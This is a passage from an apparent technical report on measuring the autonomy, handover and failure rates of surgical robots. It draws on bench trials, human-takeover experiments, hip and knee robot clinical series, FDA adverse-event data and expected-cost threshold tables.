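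With the rabbit excluded, the autonomy rate measures only how the policy performs once it has control. That is useful to the engineers who trained it, but a hospital would be using the whole machine. If the guard stopped one operation in four, a surgeon would have to perform a quarter of the operations while the published autonomy rate stayed at 100%. Yee and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting three completions in four animals and explaining what happened in the fourth.

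Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted failures more strictly in *EndoRSI*, which tested robotic endoscopes on silicone models and pig windpipes from a market. They recorded an ordinary failure when the operator ended the attempt and took over by hand, and an emergency stop when the operator halted unsafe movement. They included both in the total as unsuccessful attempts. One early control program lunged forward, typically within 0.15 seconds, and the operator had to stop all 16 attempts. Excluding emergency stops would have left that program with no attempts and no failure rate. Another program failed all 21 of its attempts with no emergency stops. Both programs had a success rate of zero, so only the separate count of emergency stops shows that the first was much more dangerous.

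Counting every stop as a failure would give the rabbit robot a failure rate of 25%. This method is reasonable for a bench test in which the attempt ends when the operator takes over. In an operation, however, the surgeon carries on after a stop, and the animal may come to no harm. The method would then give a robot with a guard that prevents an injury the same score as a robot with no guard.

The trial in the fourth rabbit is best counted as an intervention without a failure, which gives an autonomy rate of 75% and a failure rate of zero. The stop resembled a handover because the machine gave up control without the surgeon asking, but the trigger was a robot joint near its limit rather than uncertainty about the surgery. Nobody can tell whether the policy would have succeeded from a better starting position, so the stop, unlike a bench handover, cannot be classed as needed or unnecessary.

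If an arm stops after tearing tissue and the surgeon cannot repair the damage, the operation counts as both an intervention and a failure. An arm also takes some distance to stop. *ARTS* (2026) reports that in tests of a three-armed research robot, an arm travelled 0.72 mm after a safeguard stop at 10 mm per second and 7.76 mm after one at 100 mm per second. The rabbit robot had a speed limit of 50 mm per second, at which an arm with the same braking would travel nearly 4 mm. A stop is therefore much easier to call safe before the arm has moved than in the middle of a cut. The log should record the arm's speed, what it was touching and whether the current was on.

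Exclusions are defensible when the cause is unrelated to the robot and the experimenters set the rule in advance. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, the trial of teleoperated humanoids in two pigs, had three written criteria for switching to conventional surgery: an unstable animal, an inadequate view or working space, and technical limits that prevented the robot from finishing safely. The fourth rabbit would have met the third criterion, but only the first could justify an exclusion, and only if the robot had not caused the instability.

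### What a few animals can show about safety

A trial in a single animal can reveal a problem that bench tests missed. If swollen bowel doesn't fit in a tool's jaw even once, or an arm starts too close to its joint limits, engineers know they must plan for it. The rabbit trial also showed that the guard could stop the arm before it did any harm, at least in that situation.

Seeing no problems in three animals is much weaker evidence, as with SRT-H's eight gallbladders. A policy that seriously injured one animal in ten would seriously injure none of three animals 73% of the time. The 108 measurements of the closed jaw add little to the sample, because they come from less than 11 seconds of cutting in three animals. If an unusual appendix would cause the policy to cut with the jaw open, more measurements from the same three rabbits would not reveal it.

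The operator moved STAR's tool by as much as 8 mm to correct a stitch, and nobody knows how well the joins would have held without those corrections. The leak tests therefore measure the robot and its operator together. This is the right measure if the robot will always have an operator as attentive as the one in the trials, but it does not show how safe the robot would be with less supervision.

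All four rabbits in the trial survived for a week with no visible abnormality, but the surgeon removed one appendix by hand, so only three recoveries are evidence about the policy.

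## Studies of people taking over from robots

Most bench results for robots that ask for help depend on a person who almost never fails. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, and in the tissue-pulling trials a person completed all 23 manipulations that the robot handed over under the position threshold. Those trials were more realistic than most earlier research on such robots, which, according to Thompson and colleagues, mainly used simulated tasks and simulated supervisors. But 23 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. The person also knew that a request might come and could take over without hurrying.

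### What surgical studies have measured

A proper test would have surgeons supervise a robot that hands over control at unpredictable moments. It would record how soon they act, what errors they make just after the handover and which failures they miss when no alarm sounds. Experiments like this are hard to find in surgery. Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed robots that assist a surgeon autonomously during keyhole operations. Of the 96 papers they read in full, they dropped 41 for reporting nothing about human factors and kept 32. About 70% of these concerned robots that move the endoscope, and the rest concerned tasks such as pulling tissue or suctioning blood. All the tests used artificial models, simulations or tissue outside the body.

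The results were mostly favourable. Surgeons reported less workload when a robot did the suctioning, and a robot that automatically passed the needle cut suturing time by 20%. These results are for robots that were working properly. The review's summaries of the 32 studies list workload, time and usability, but not the time needed to regain control or errors after control switched. Some relevant evidence may be in the 14 papers that Colan and colleagues excluded because the surgeon and robot shared control.

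Surgeons' ordinary error rates are better documented. Hutchinson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments*, labelled errors in recordings of people suturing and passing needles with a teleoperated robot. How often people made errors in carrying out a movement varied with the task, the movement and the operator's skill. A single human failure rate therefore can't be accurate for all steps and all surgeons, even before accounting for any difficulty a handover adds.

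### The first seconds after an alarm

The closest experiment to a surgical handover used a surgeon's console for driving. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2025), Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues attached a steering wheel to the hand controls of a da Vinci and connected it to a driving simulator. Fifteen licensed drivers kept their heads out of the console and typed text messages while the car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds an alarm sounded, and the driver had to look into the console and take control. A pedestrian stepped into the road three seconds ahead of the car in the true alarms but stayed on the pavement in the false ones.

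Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to make their first control movement in runs without a collision and 2.8 seconds in runs with one, so reacting faster did not noticeably help. Their understanding of the scene may have mattered more. After each run they answered questions such as what had caused the emergency, and in the last two of the four scenarios, drivers with better answers collided less often. This evidence is fairly weak, because the link was not significant over all the runs, and the results in those two scenarios would not remain significant after the usual correction for testing four scenarios separately.

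*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of driving research, gives an almost identical average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Urgency generally made drivers faster, while doing something else, especially something mentally demanding, tended to slow them down. In the review, takeover time runs from the request to the start of manual driving, so a driver can take over quickly and still drive badly.

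Unlike a car, a surgical robot can usually stop its arms and wait for help, but the patient's condition can worsen in the meantime. The wrist-camera detector described earlier raised its alarm about a second after a failure began. If a surgeon then took as long to respond as these drivers did, the total delay would be nearly four seconds. That delay is harmless when a needle is lying on a practice pad, but a cut artery would bleed throughout it. A surgeon already looking into the console might respond faster, and one doing something else might take much longer.

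### Requests that turn out to be needless

An unnecessary handover can cause harm as well as delay, because the person may make an error that the robot would have avoided. In the driving experiment, collisions rose in the second scenario, where the alarm was false but a car was approaching in the other lane. Most of these collisions were with the kerb. All the drivers met the scenarios in the same order, so inexperience may explain part of the increase. But no pedestrian was in danger, and the handover itself created the emergency.

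Surgical trainees have had similar trouble with needless stops. In one experiment, 14 novices removed bone behind the ear of an artificial skull, with and without a navigation system that stops the drill near nerves and blood vessels. The system prevented injuries, which occurred in three of the 14 operations without it. But the drill also stopped often for other reasons, such as a tracking camera losing sight of it, and the trainees had to look up from the microscope to find out why. With the system, they took 100 minutes instead of 64 and reported much more frustration. They also responded more slowly to a separate signal, which suggests they had less attention to spare.

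In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), participants performed a tracking task while supervising a robot that collected objects. Their average trust rating was 7.37 after the robot succeeded, 7.03 after it asked for help and 6.6 after it failed. Compared with success, trust fell about half as much after a request as after a failure. However, performance on the tracking task dropped below 75% whenever participants interrupted the robot.

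*Alarm fatigue* is a different problem, in which people respond late or not at all after too many false alarms. Four driving scenarios or two drilling sessions are too few to show it. The tissue-pulling detector could cause it, because about four in five of its requests would be unnecessary if the robot failed only 5% of manipulations. Nobody has shown how surgeons would respond after many unnecessary requests.

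### Who takes over, and with what controls

Experience affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues asked 27 people to watch the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each recording, the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. Participants could intervene once per recording by marking a place for the robot to go. The experimenters then continued the simulation to measure how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

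The 11 novices intervened earlier than the intermediate and experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The robot covered more ground after intermediate and experienced operators intervened than it did alone, but novices' interventions made no significant difference to the area covered. Some novices made things worse, for instance by sending the robot into a narrow tunnel. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake there until late in the run, and only a few people recognised and corrected it.

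Participants' confidence did not reflect their competence. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8, and the intermediate group 4.2. The experienced group had only five members, and the tests of timing and placement appear to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four. The differences between groups are therefore less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

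Jiang and colleagues defined expertise by familiarity with robots, AI and the simulator, so a surgeon who has performed thousands of operations could be a novice at judging whether an autonomous robot is in trouble. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help explicitly, which somewhat supports handovers over takeovers. An inexperienced supervisor would then know when to act, but might still not know what to do.

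A takeover can also cause damage that autonomy would have avoided. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes 16 search-and-rescue missions with real robots. One operator recalled that the team had rolled robots over and damaged them while switching from autonomous to manual control. This is one person's account and gives no rate, but the operators were trained and knew the robots.

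The design of the controls also affects how well people take over. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), people used a robot arm to clear staged faults in an automated laboratory, such as a dropped glass vial. One control scheme put every movement on a single knob, and the other moved two of the three rotations to separate keys. Operators tended to finish sooner and rotate the arm less with the separate keys. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) tested ways for an operator to steer a robotic hand after taking over. In one task, the best method produced 87.5% fewer failed grasps than ordinary teleoperation. It also narrowed the gap between operators' completion times from 18 seconds to under six. Some apparent human error after a handover is therefore caused by the equipment, and engineers can reduce it.

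Few experiments report how often a human recovery fails outright. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) reports this for an industrial robot that tightens bolts. The operator failed in one of 20 manual trials, when the robot collided with itself. The robot stopped and the operator was informed, so the operator could try again. The failure rate was 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%.

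### When the rescue fails

The most detailed record of failed rescues is in *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which a vision-language model, GPT-6 Astra, rather than a person, supervised a robot in 200 simulated kitchen scenes. The system, RoboHarness-Zero, normally leaves the robot's own control policy in charge. If progress stalls, the supervisor first rewords the instruction. If the robot then fails physically a second time, or drops something, the supervisor can move the arm itself for a limited number of steps before returning control. The table groups the scenes by the strongest help the supervisor gave. The last column shows how many of the same scenes the robot completed in a separate run without a supervisor.

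| Strongest help given | Scenes | Completed with the supervisor | Completed by the robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 102 (98%) | 92 (88%) |
| Instruction reworded | 31 | 19 (61%) | 9 (29%) |
| Supervisor took over the arm | 65 | 20 (31%) | 14 (22%) |
| All scenes | 200 | 141 (71%) | 115 (58%) |

Treating the AI supervisor as a stand-in for the surgeon gives an autonomy rate of 52% per scene and a failure rate of 29.5%. The robot could not complete 48 scenes either alone or with supervision. The supervisor intervened in 46 of these, so detection was rarely the problem. The failures came after the intervention, for example when a corrective grasp missed or a retry failed.

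Takeovers failed in 45 of 65 scenes, or 69%. The supervisor took over mainly in scenes that had already gone wrong, and the robot did even worse on them alone, so this rate doesn't mean that taking over was a mistake. Still, takeovers added only six completed scenes out of 65, while rewording the instruction added ten out of 31. Some of these gains would have happened anyway. When Shen and colleagues ran the robot again with no supervisor, repeating the original instruction every eight seconds, it completed three of the 15 scenes gained through takeovers.

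Returning control to the robot also caused failures. After five of the takeovers, the robot's policy could not find or select its target from where the supervisor had left the arm. In surgery, a surgeon who helps with one stitch and then lets the robot continue could leave the tissue in a state the robot has never encountered. Experiments that end once the person finishes the handed-over step, such as the tissue-pulling trials, cannot detect these failures.

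The 69% figure is not a reliable estimate for surgeons, because the AI supervisor used simple programmed motions and some failures came from a flaw in its tools that kept the gripper closed after a missed grasp. The advantage of early help does apply to surgeons, since a person called after two failed attempts has to deal with whatever those attempts have done.

### Less practice and less attention

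A robot that makes fewer requests, however, leaves the surgeon with less practice. In the earlier example, the robot hands over 2% of its steps and misses failures on another 0.2%, in procedures of 20 steps. A surgeon who performs 100 such procedures a year would take control for about 40 steps instead of performing all 2,000. About 36 of those 40 would be steps that the robot was about to fail, so the surgeon would get little routine practice to prepare for them. The surgeon would also have to notice about four failures a year that came without an alarm.

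Psychologists use the term *automation complacency* for the attention problem in which people check an automated system too rarely and so miss its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure this tendency, summarises earlier experiments which found that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. A surgical robot that prompts the surgeon more often might therefore restore some of the surgeon's attention, but probably not all of it.

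Other evidence suggests the opposite, that people trust robots too little. The search-and-rescue operators managed their robots closely at first and later thought they should have relied on them more. The novices in the tunnel experiment stepped in too early. Such people would do better if they trusted the robot more, and more requests would only give them more chances to interfere. The two bodies of evidence are compatible if people start out too suspicious of a robot and grow too trusting after a long run of successes. Experiments that last an afternoon would then mostly show the early suspicion.

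In medicine, researchers have measured over-reliance mainly in image reading. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes that wrong AI prompts increase false positives in radiology and pathology and lead doctors to reverse correct diagnoses. For operating skill, that review and *The digital scalpel* draw on automation research in other fields, especially aviation. Patients interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* also raised this concern, and all expected the surgeon to be physically present while a robot operated.

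Loss of skill is not inevitable. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* argues that AI does harm when it replaces a trainee's reasoning instead of supporting it, and proposes checking whether performance lasts after the guidance is removed. Researchers ran a similar test of the drill that stops itself. Twenty-one medical students each practised five operations, 11 of them with the system and the other ten without it, and then all of them operated unaided. No one in either group injured a protected structure, and the researchers found no significant effect on how well the students learned. However, the groups were small, and the students held the drill throughout, while a surgeon who only watches a robot sew gets no such practice. None of these sources measures how well surgeons take over after months of supervising an autonomous robot.

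### Which human failure rates are defensible

The bench results are based on the assumption that people never fail after taking over. Dropping that assumption changes the results, though not always by much. In the tissue-pulling trials, the position threshold missed two failures and handed over 23 of the 40 trials. The table shows what the failure rate would be if people failed some of those 23.

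| Human failure rate after a handover | Source of the value | Resulting failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Observed in the trials themselves | 5% |
| 5% | Operator of the bolting robot | 8% |
| 12% | Highest rate compatible with 23 successes | 12% |
| 69% | AI supervisor in simulated kitchens | 45% |

The robot alone failed 52.5% of the trials, so handing over helps in every row. Handovers can add failures when the robot is better at its task. In the earlier example, the robot alone would fail only 50 of 1,000 manipulations, and the detector hands over about 245, most of which the robot would have completed. Handovers would therefore increase total failures if people failed more than about 18% of them.

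Assuming a failure rate of zero after a person takes over is defensible only for bench tasks like those on chicken and beef, where an operator has already shown that the robot can reach the target and there is no time pressure. For an operation, the best starting value is the rate at which the same surgeons fail the same kind of step when they do all the work themselves. Researchers can measure that rate once they define failure. For example, the surgeon in the STAR pig trials often repositioned the needle yet produced a strong join. The surgeons' rate should count only errors that remain after their own corrections if it is to be comparable with a robot failure rate that ignores successful retries.

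The surgeon's ordinary failure rate is probably a minimum for steps the robot hands over, because a good detector hands over harder steps than average and the surgeon has to work out what the robot has done. The size of the increase is a guess, as were the 1% and 10% in the earlier example of 1,000 steps. Any allowance for alarm fatigue or lost practice is even more speculative, because no surgical measurement supports a particular number. Until one does, designers can calculate results for a range of values, starting at the surgeon's ordinary rate, and see where the threshold rule and the best policy change.

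Researchers could measure the missing value without a patient. Levendovics and colleagues measured handovers in driving with only a research console, a simulator and 15 volunteers. Surgeons could use the same console to supervise a robot sewing synthetic tissue. The robot would hand over some stitches without warning, including a few after an hour without problems.

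## Records from operating rooms

Since the 1990s, surgeons have used robots that cut bone by themselves. The records of those operations include how the patients fared afterwards, which bench tests cannot measure. These robots run physical checks, such as whether the bone has moved or lies outside the arm's reach, but do not estimate their chance of failing the next cut. If a check fails, the robot stops, and the surgeon either fixes the problem and restarts it or finishes by hand. Surgeons call finishing by hand a *conversion*, and their papers also describe the robotic operation as aborted or abandoned.

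### ROBODOC and 74 hips

ROBODOC is a robot arm that mills a cavity in the thigh bone to fit a hip implant, following a plan the surgeon has made on a scan. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 80 patients to manual hip replacement and 74 to ROBODOC. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), the system failed and the surgeon switched to the manual technique. The autonomy rate for the milling was therefore 82% per operation.

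In the other 61 operations, the robot was accurate. The patients' legs differed in length by an average of 0.18 cm, compared with 0.96 cm after manual surgery, and the implant's stem was better aligned with the bone. But the new joint later dislocated in 11 of the 61 patients (18%), compared with 3 of 80 (4%) in the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp. In all eight, the surgeons found a ruptured tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. Only two patients in the manual group needed another operation, both because of infections. Honl and colleagues believe that muscle damage caused the extra dislocations.

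Most of these operations would probably have passed a bench test that compared the cavity with the plan. The robot's autonomous success rate was 82% if success means that it finished milling, but at most 68% (50 of 74) if the joint must also stay in place for two years.

Other surgeons had better results with the same robot. *Active Robotics for Total Hip Arthroplasty* describes a German series of 870 first-time hip replacements with complication rates similar to those of conventional surgery and no thigh bone fractures during the operation. *Evidence for robots* describes another trial, of 75 hips, in which severe embolic events (blockages caused by material entering the bloodstream) were less common with ROBODOC than with manual surgery. The route to the joint may explain some of the difference. Honl's surgeons reached the hip from the front and side, whereas those in an early US trial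 went in from behind. The damage may therefore have come from making room for the robot along a particular route rather than from the milling itself.

#### The 13 patients who were switched

Honl and colleagues give dislocation and revision rates for the 61 completed robotic operations, leaving out the 13 patients whose surgeons switched to manual surgery. Including those patients puts the dislocation rate for all attempts between 11 in 74 (15%), if none of them had a dislocation, and 24 in 74 (32%), if all of them did. Even the lower figure is four times the rate in the manual group, so the main finding still holds.

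Leaving out the robot's failed cases also weakens the randomisation. If the robot tended to fail on difficult hips, the 61 left in the robot group were easier than average, while the manual group kept its difficult patients.

Later papers repeat the omission. *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip arthroplasty*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, and *Active Robotics for Total Hip Arthroplasty* both list the size of Honl's robotic group as 61. Anyone who used that figure as the number of attempts would get an autonomy rate of 100%.

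### Robots that cut knees

In a knee replacement, the robot has to shape the ends of the thigh bone and the shin bone. Nogalo, Meena and colleagues (2022) reviewed 21 studies in *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* and found aborted operations in three. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports on the first 100 knees operated on with ROBODOC. CASPAR was a similar early robot.

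| Series | Switched or aborted | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC, first 100 knees | 5 of 100 (5%) | Technical problems |
| CASPAR, knees | 1 of 70 (1%) | Defective marker |
| ROBODOC, series published in 2011 | 22 of 100 (22%) | Various, from planning to milling |
| ROBODOC, randomised knee trial | 3 of 31 (10%) | One motor error, two workspace errors at the shin bone |

These rates differ partly because researchers started counting aborted operations at different stages. Nogalo and colleagues break down the 22 aborted operations in the 2011 series by stage: two during planning, five under anaesthesia but before the first incision, five after the surgeon had exposed the joint, and ten after milling began. A count that starts at the first incision therefore includes only 15 of them.

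| Counting starts at | Operations that got this far | Aborted from then on | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| First incision | 93 | 15 | 16% |
| Start of milling | 88 | 10 | 11% |

A hospital needs the first rate to schedule its operating rooms, and an engineer needs the last to improve the cutter. Abandoning the robot during planning does the patient almost no harm, but abandoning it during milling leaves the surgeon with a partly cut bone.

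Aborts also depend on which patients the surgeons accept. *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* reports ten aborted robotic operations on knees damaged by repeated bleeding. In six, the bone was so deformed that the points the robot needed to locate it no longer existed. In the other four, the tendon below the kneecap got in the way of the milling.

*Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty* reports switch rates of 1% to 22% in the literature and links some switches to surgeons who were still learning to use the system. According to *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, a member of the manufacturer's staff must be present to control the robot and fix workspace errors, which occur when the knee is out of the arm's range. These errors are common, but only those that the staff cannot fix lead to a conversion. The published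 abort rate therefore leaves out errors that people fixed, much as STITCH 2.0's 100% stitch success rate did.

#### Both rates from one trial

A US trial tested the TSolution One, ROBODOC's successor, on 115 knee patients. The robot completed all its planned cutting in 107 operations, an autonomy rate of 93%. In three of the other eight, it never started, because someone accidentally shut it off in one and it failed its workspace check in two. In the remaining five, it milled the thigh bone, but the surgeon cut all or part of the shin bone by hand. The robot completed its planned cutting on 219 of 230 bones, or 95%.

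Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019) reproduces the summary that the manufacturer submitted to the FDA. The trial's main measure of effectiveness was whether the leg's alignment was within 3° of the plan three months after surgery. The summary reports 15 misaligned legs among all 115 patients. Twelve of these were among 107 of those patients, and the other three were among the remaining eight.

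| Who did the cutting | Patients | Misaligned legs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, all of it | 107 | 12 (11%) |
| Surgeon, some or all of it | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| All patients | 115 | 15 (13%) |

If failure means misalignment, the autonomous success rate was 83% (95 of 115) and the failure rate was 13%. The 38% is a rare clinical estimate of how often surgeons fail after a robot stops. It is close to the 32% misalignment rate given in the summary for conventional knee replacement, which is consistent with using a surgeon's ordinary failure rate as a starting value. But the estimate is based on eight patients, and three or more of the 15 misaligned legs would fall among them by chance about 7% of the time.

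None of the trial's 115 patients had any of the seven serious complications it tracked, which included nerve injury, fracture and dislocation. Published rates for these complications add up to 7.6%, or about nine cases in 115 patients. However, the trial had no manual surgery group, and it excluded patients with severe deformity or previous open surgery on the knee. The haemophilia series suggests that such exclusions reduce the number of aborted operations.

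### What clearance documents contain

The FDA summary gives a failure rate for the TSolution One but no count of conversions. The only sign of them is the drop from 115 patients in the first analysis to 107 in the second, which the summary does not explain.

Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data in the documents of only 19 of the 49 cleared robots. These included all three robots at level 3 and three of the four at level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1. Their summary table of the more autonomous robots lists features, specialty, regulatory route and use of machine learning, but not intervention or failure rates.

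The regulatory route helps explain the gap. Forty-four of the 49 robots came through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device's documents did not include an autonomy rate, the manufacturer has no earlier rate to compare with the new device's. Lee and colleagues also note that the FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that the surgeon directly and continuously controls every cleared system. That description fits poorly with a machine that mills bone while the surgeon watches, and a regulator that assumes continuous control has little reason to ask how often the surgeon took over.

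### When a laser loses its grip on the eye

In laser eye surgery, interrupted operations can be counted by how often the suction on the eye breaks. In small-incision lenticule extraction (SMILE), a treatment for short sight, a laser cuts a thin, lens-shaped piece of tissue inside the cornea, and the surgeon pulls it out through a small incision. Suction holds the eye in place while the laser cuts, but it can break if the patient squeezes the eyelids or suddenly rotates the eye. According to *Risk factors and incidence of suction loss during small incision lenticule extraction*, the laser then immediately switches to a repair mode, and the surgeon either continues with SMILE or converts to LASIK, an older laser operation.

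Published rates of suction loss range from 0.17% to 5.06%. If nothing else interrupted the laser, its autonomy rate would be between about 95% and 99.8% per operation. If some surgeons restore the suction and let the laser finish, the rate of conversion to another technique must be lower than the rate of suction loss. In this report, a restart counts as a correction, while a conversion hands the rest of the original plan back to the surgeon.

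These stops are easier to judge than those of a bone-milling robot. Nearly all of them are necessary, because a laser that kept firing at a loose eye would cut in the wrong place. But the suction sensor cannot detect other problems. Even after the laser finishes without interruption, surgeons sometimes struggle to remove the piece of tissue or tear the incision. A low rate of suction loss is therefore weak evidence that few operations go wrong.

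*Clinical outcomes of the immediate reapplication of small-incision lenticule extraction* cites several studies in which patients did about as well after a stop as after uneventful surgery, and one in which they did worse. Depending on how far the laser got before stopping, the surgeon can restart at once, reprogram the cut, switch to another laser technique or postpone the operation.

### Breakdown or prudence

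Conversion rates are also available for teleoperated robots. The surgeon controls these robots throughout, so the rates don't measure autonomy, but they show how many different events can count as a conversion.

*Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations with the Senhance, a robot that surgeons control from a console. The robot malfunctioned in ten operations, but the surgeons converted only three to another surgical method, mostly because of difficult anatomy. Counting conversions as robot failures would have missed most of the malfunctions and included anatomical problems instead.

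Conversion rates also leave out how serious each event was. In *Comparison of short-term surgical outcomes using da Vinci S, Si and Xi*, surgeons converted 2 of 30 stomach cancer operations (6.7%) with an older da Vinci model and 1 of 98 (1.0%) with a newer one. Both conversions with the older model followed machine trouble, and the patients lost 30 and 85 ml of blood. The conversion with the newer model followed an injury to the portal vein, a large vessel leading to the liver, and that patient lost 2,540 ml. If each conversion counts as one failure, the older model's failure rate is about 6.5 times the newer model's.

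Even the people in the operating room sometimes could not tell whether a surgeon had converted to open surgery because the robot had failed or as a precaution. A nurse interviewed for *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI* recalled a power failure during an operation. The robot restarted, but the nurse warned the surgeon that it might be unstable, and the surgeon chose to continue with open surgery. The robot might have worked without trouble for the rest of the operation. A surgeon who trusted it more would have converted less often but taken a greater risk.

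Record-keeping also affects the rate. In *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1*, surgeons at a British hospital abandoned the robot in 2 of 39 documented cases, or 5%. The series had 50 patients, but the hospital introduced its checklist in stages, so 11 cases have no entry for abandonment. Depending on what happened in those 11, the true rate could be from 4% to 26%. *Robotic-Guided Spine Surgery* reports that surgeons abandoned the robotic arm in nine cases, and that the final evaluation excluded screws placed afterward. As with ROBODOC, the results therefore show only how well the robot works when surgeons keep using it.

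These spine robots guide the surgeon's instruments and do not cut by themselves, yet surgeons abandon them. This casts some doubt on the finding by Nogalo and colleagues that only knee robots that cut by themselves had reports of aborted operations. Surgeons may also abandon knee robots that do not cut by themselves and not record it, particularly if they are already holding the saw and can continue without the robot.

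### Adverse-event reports

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* analysed 521 reports on robotic hip replacements from 2017 to 2021. Seventy-one described a conversion to manual surgery, 77 an injury to the patient and 146 a delay, which averaged 17.9 minutes. Broken or faulty hardware was the most common problem.

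The 71 conversions are about 14% of the reports, but the conversion rate is unknown because MAUDE does not record how many operations went well. If surgeons had performed 10,000 robotic hip replacements in those years and reported every conversion, the rate would be 0.7%, but it would be 0.07% if they had performed 100,000. The true number of conversions could also be much higher than 71, since nobody knows how many went unreported. The article gives the share of conversions as 13.0% of 521 reports, but 71 is 13.0% of the 546 separate events that those reports describe.

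Larger totals are no more informative, because a popular, safe robot could easily generate more reports than a dangerous one that few hospitals own. An unofficial page on a later clearance of the knee robot, also titled *TSolution One Total Knee Application*, lists 13,916 reports, including 11 deaths and 2,799 injuries. The reports cover every device in the same regulatory category, and according to the page, the FDA has not validated them.

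Unnecessary handovers almost never appear in such a database. If a robot stops as designed and the surgeon finishes without trouble, nothing has malfunctioned and nobody is hurt, so there is little reason to file a report. Missed failures appear only if someone connects the injury with the robot. A surgeon treating a dislocated hip months after an accurate milling might well regard it as an ordinary complication. The reports are most useful for finding specific faults. For example, 110 of the 546 events involved a break in the handle or platform used to hammer the implant into place, and engineers can fix that without knowing how many operations took place.

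### Judging a switch afterwards

Surgeons, unlike experimenters on the bench, cannot let a robot carry on to see whether a switch to manual control was necessary. In the TSolution One trial, three of the eight patients whose surgeons did some or all of the cutting ended up with misaligned legs. If the robot had been able to finish those eight operations, it might have misaligned anywhere from none to all eight of the legs, so the switches could have added as many as three failures or prevented as many as five. For some of the eight, this comparison hardly makes sense because the robot's arm could not reach the bone.

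A randomised trial can avoid part of this problem by comparing everyone assigned to the robot, including those whose surgeons switched to manual surgery, with everyone assigned to the manual group. The difference measures the combined effect of the robot, its safety stops and the surgeon's rescues. It does not show whether any particular stop was needed, or whether a robot with looser limits would have done better. Honl and colleagues ran a randomised trial but excluded the switched patients from the complication rates. The TSolution One trial included its switched patients but used patients from earlier studies as the comparison group.

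## Weighing failures against handovers

Choosing a robot's threshold means deciding how many handovers are worth accepting to prevent one failure. In some methods the user states that number explicitly, and in others the user sets it implicitly through a limit or a ratio. The 40 tissue-pulling trials on chicken and beef are useful for comparing these methods because Thompson and colleagues recorded both whether the robot needed help in each trial and whether it requested it.

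### Expected cost

The most direct method adds up the harm. Let *R* be the cost of one failure measured in handovers, which is *F*/*D* in the notation of the threshold rule. The cost of a policy is then:

cost = handovers + *R* × failures

The table applies this to five policies. A person doing every trial counts as 40 handovers, and for now the person never fails.

| Policy | Handovers | Failures | Cheapest when one failure costs |
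|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0 | 21 | under 1.2 handovers |
| Position threshold | 23 | 2 | 1.2 to 6 handovers |
| Rotation threshold | 27 | 2 | never |
| Both thresholds (either can trigger a handover) | 29 | 1 | 6 to 11 handovers |
| Person does every trial | 40 | 0 | over 11 handovers |

The position threshold adds 23 handovers and prevents 19 failures, so it is worthwhile if one failure is worse than about 1.2 handovers (23/19). Also using the rotation threshold adds six more handovers and prevents one more failure. Handing the remaining 11 trials to the person prevents the last failure. The rotation threshold alone is not the best choice at any weighting.

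This method uses both counts and states the value judgement openly as a single number, but that number is hard to find. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) notes that the consequences of errors and rejections are hard to compare when they have different physical units. In surgery, for example, it is hard to compare minutes of a surgeon's time with a patient's torn bowel.

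The switching points are also imprecise. The one at 6 depends on a single failure among six trials. A 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from 0.4% to 64%, so the true switching point could be anywhere from under 2 to over 200.

#### When the person can fail

Surgeons' failure rate after a handover is still unmeasured, so the next table repeats the calculation for three assumed rates. The first three columns of results give expected failures in 40 trials, and the last two give the value of *R* at which the best policy changes.

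| Human failure rate | Position threshold | Both thresholds | Person does all | Position to both | Both to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| 5% | 3.15 | 2.45 | 2 | 8.6 | 24 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4 | 15 | never |

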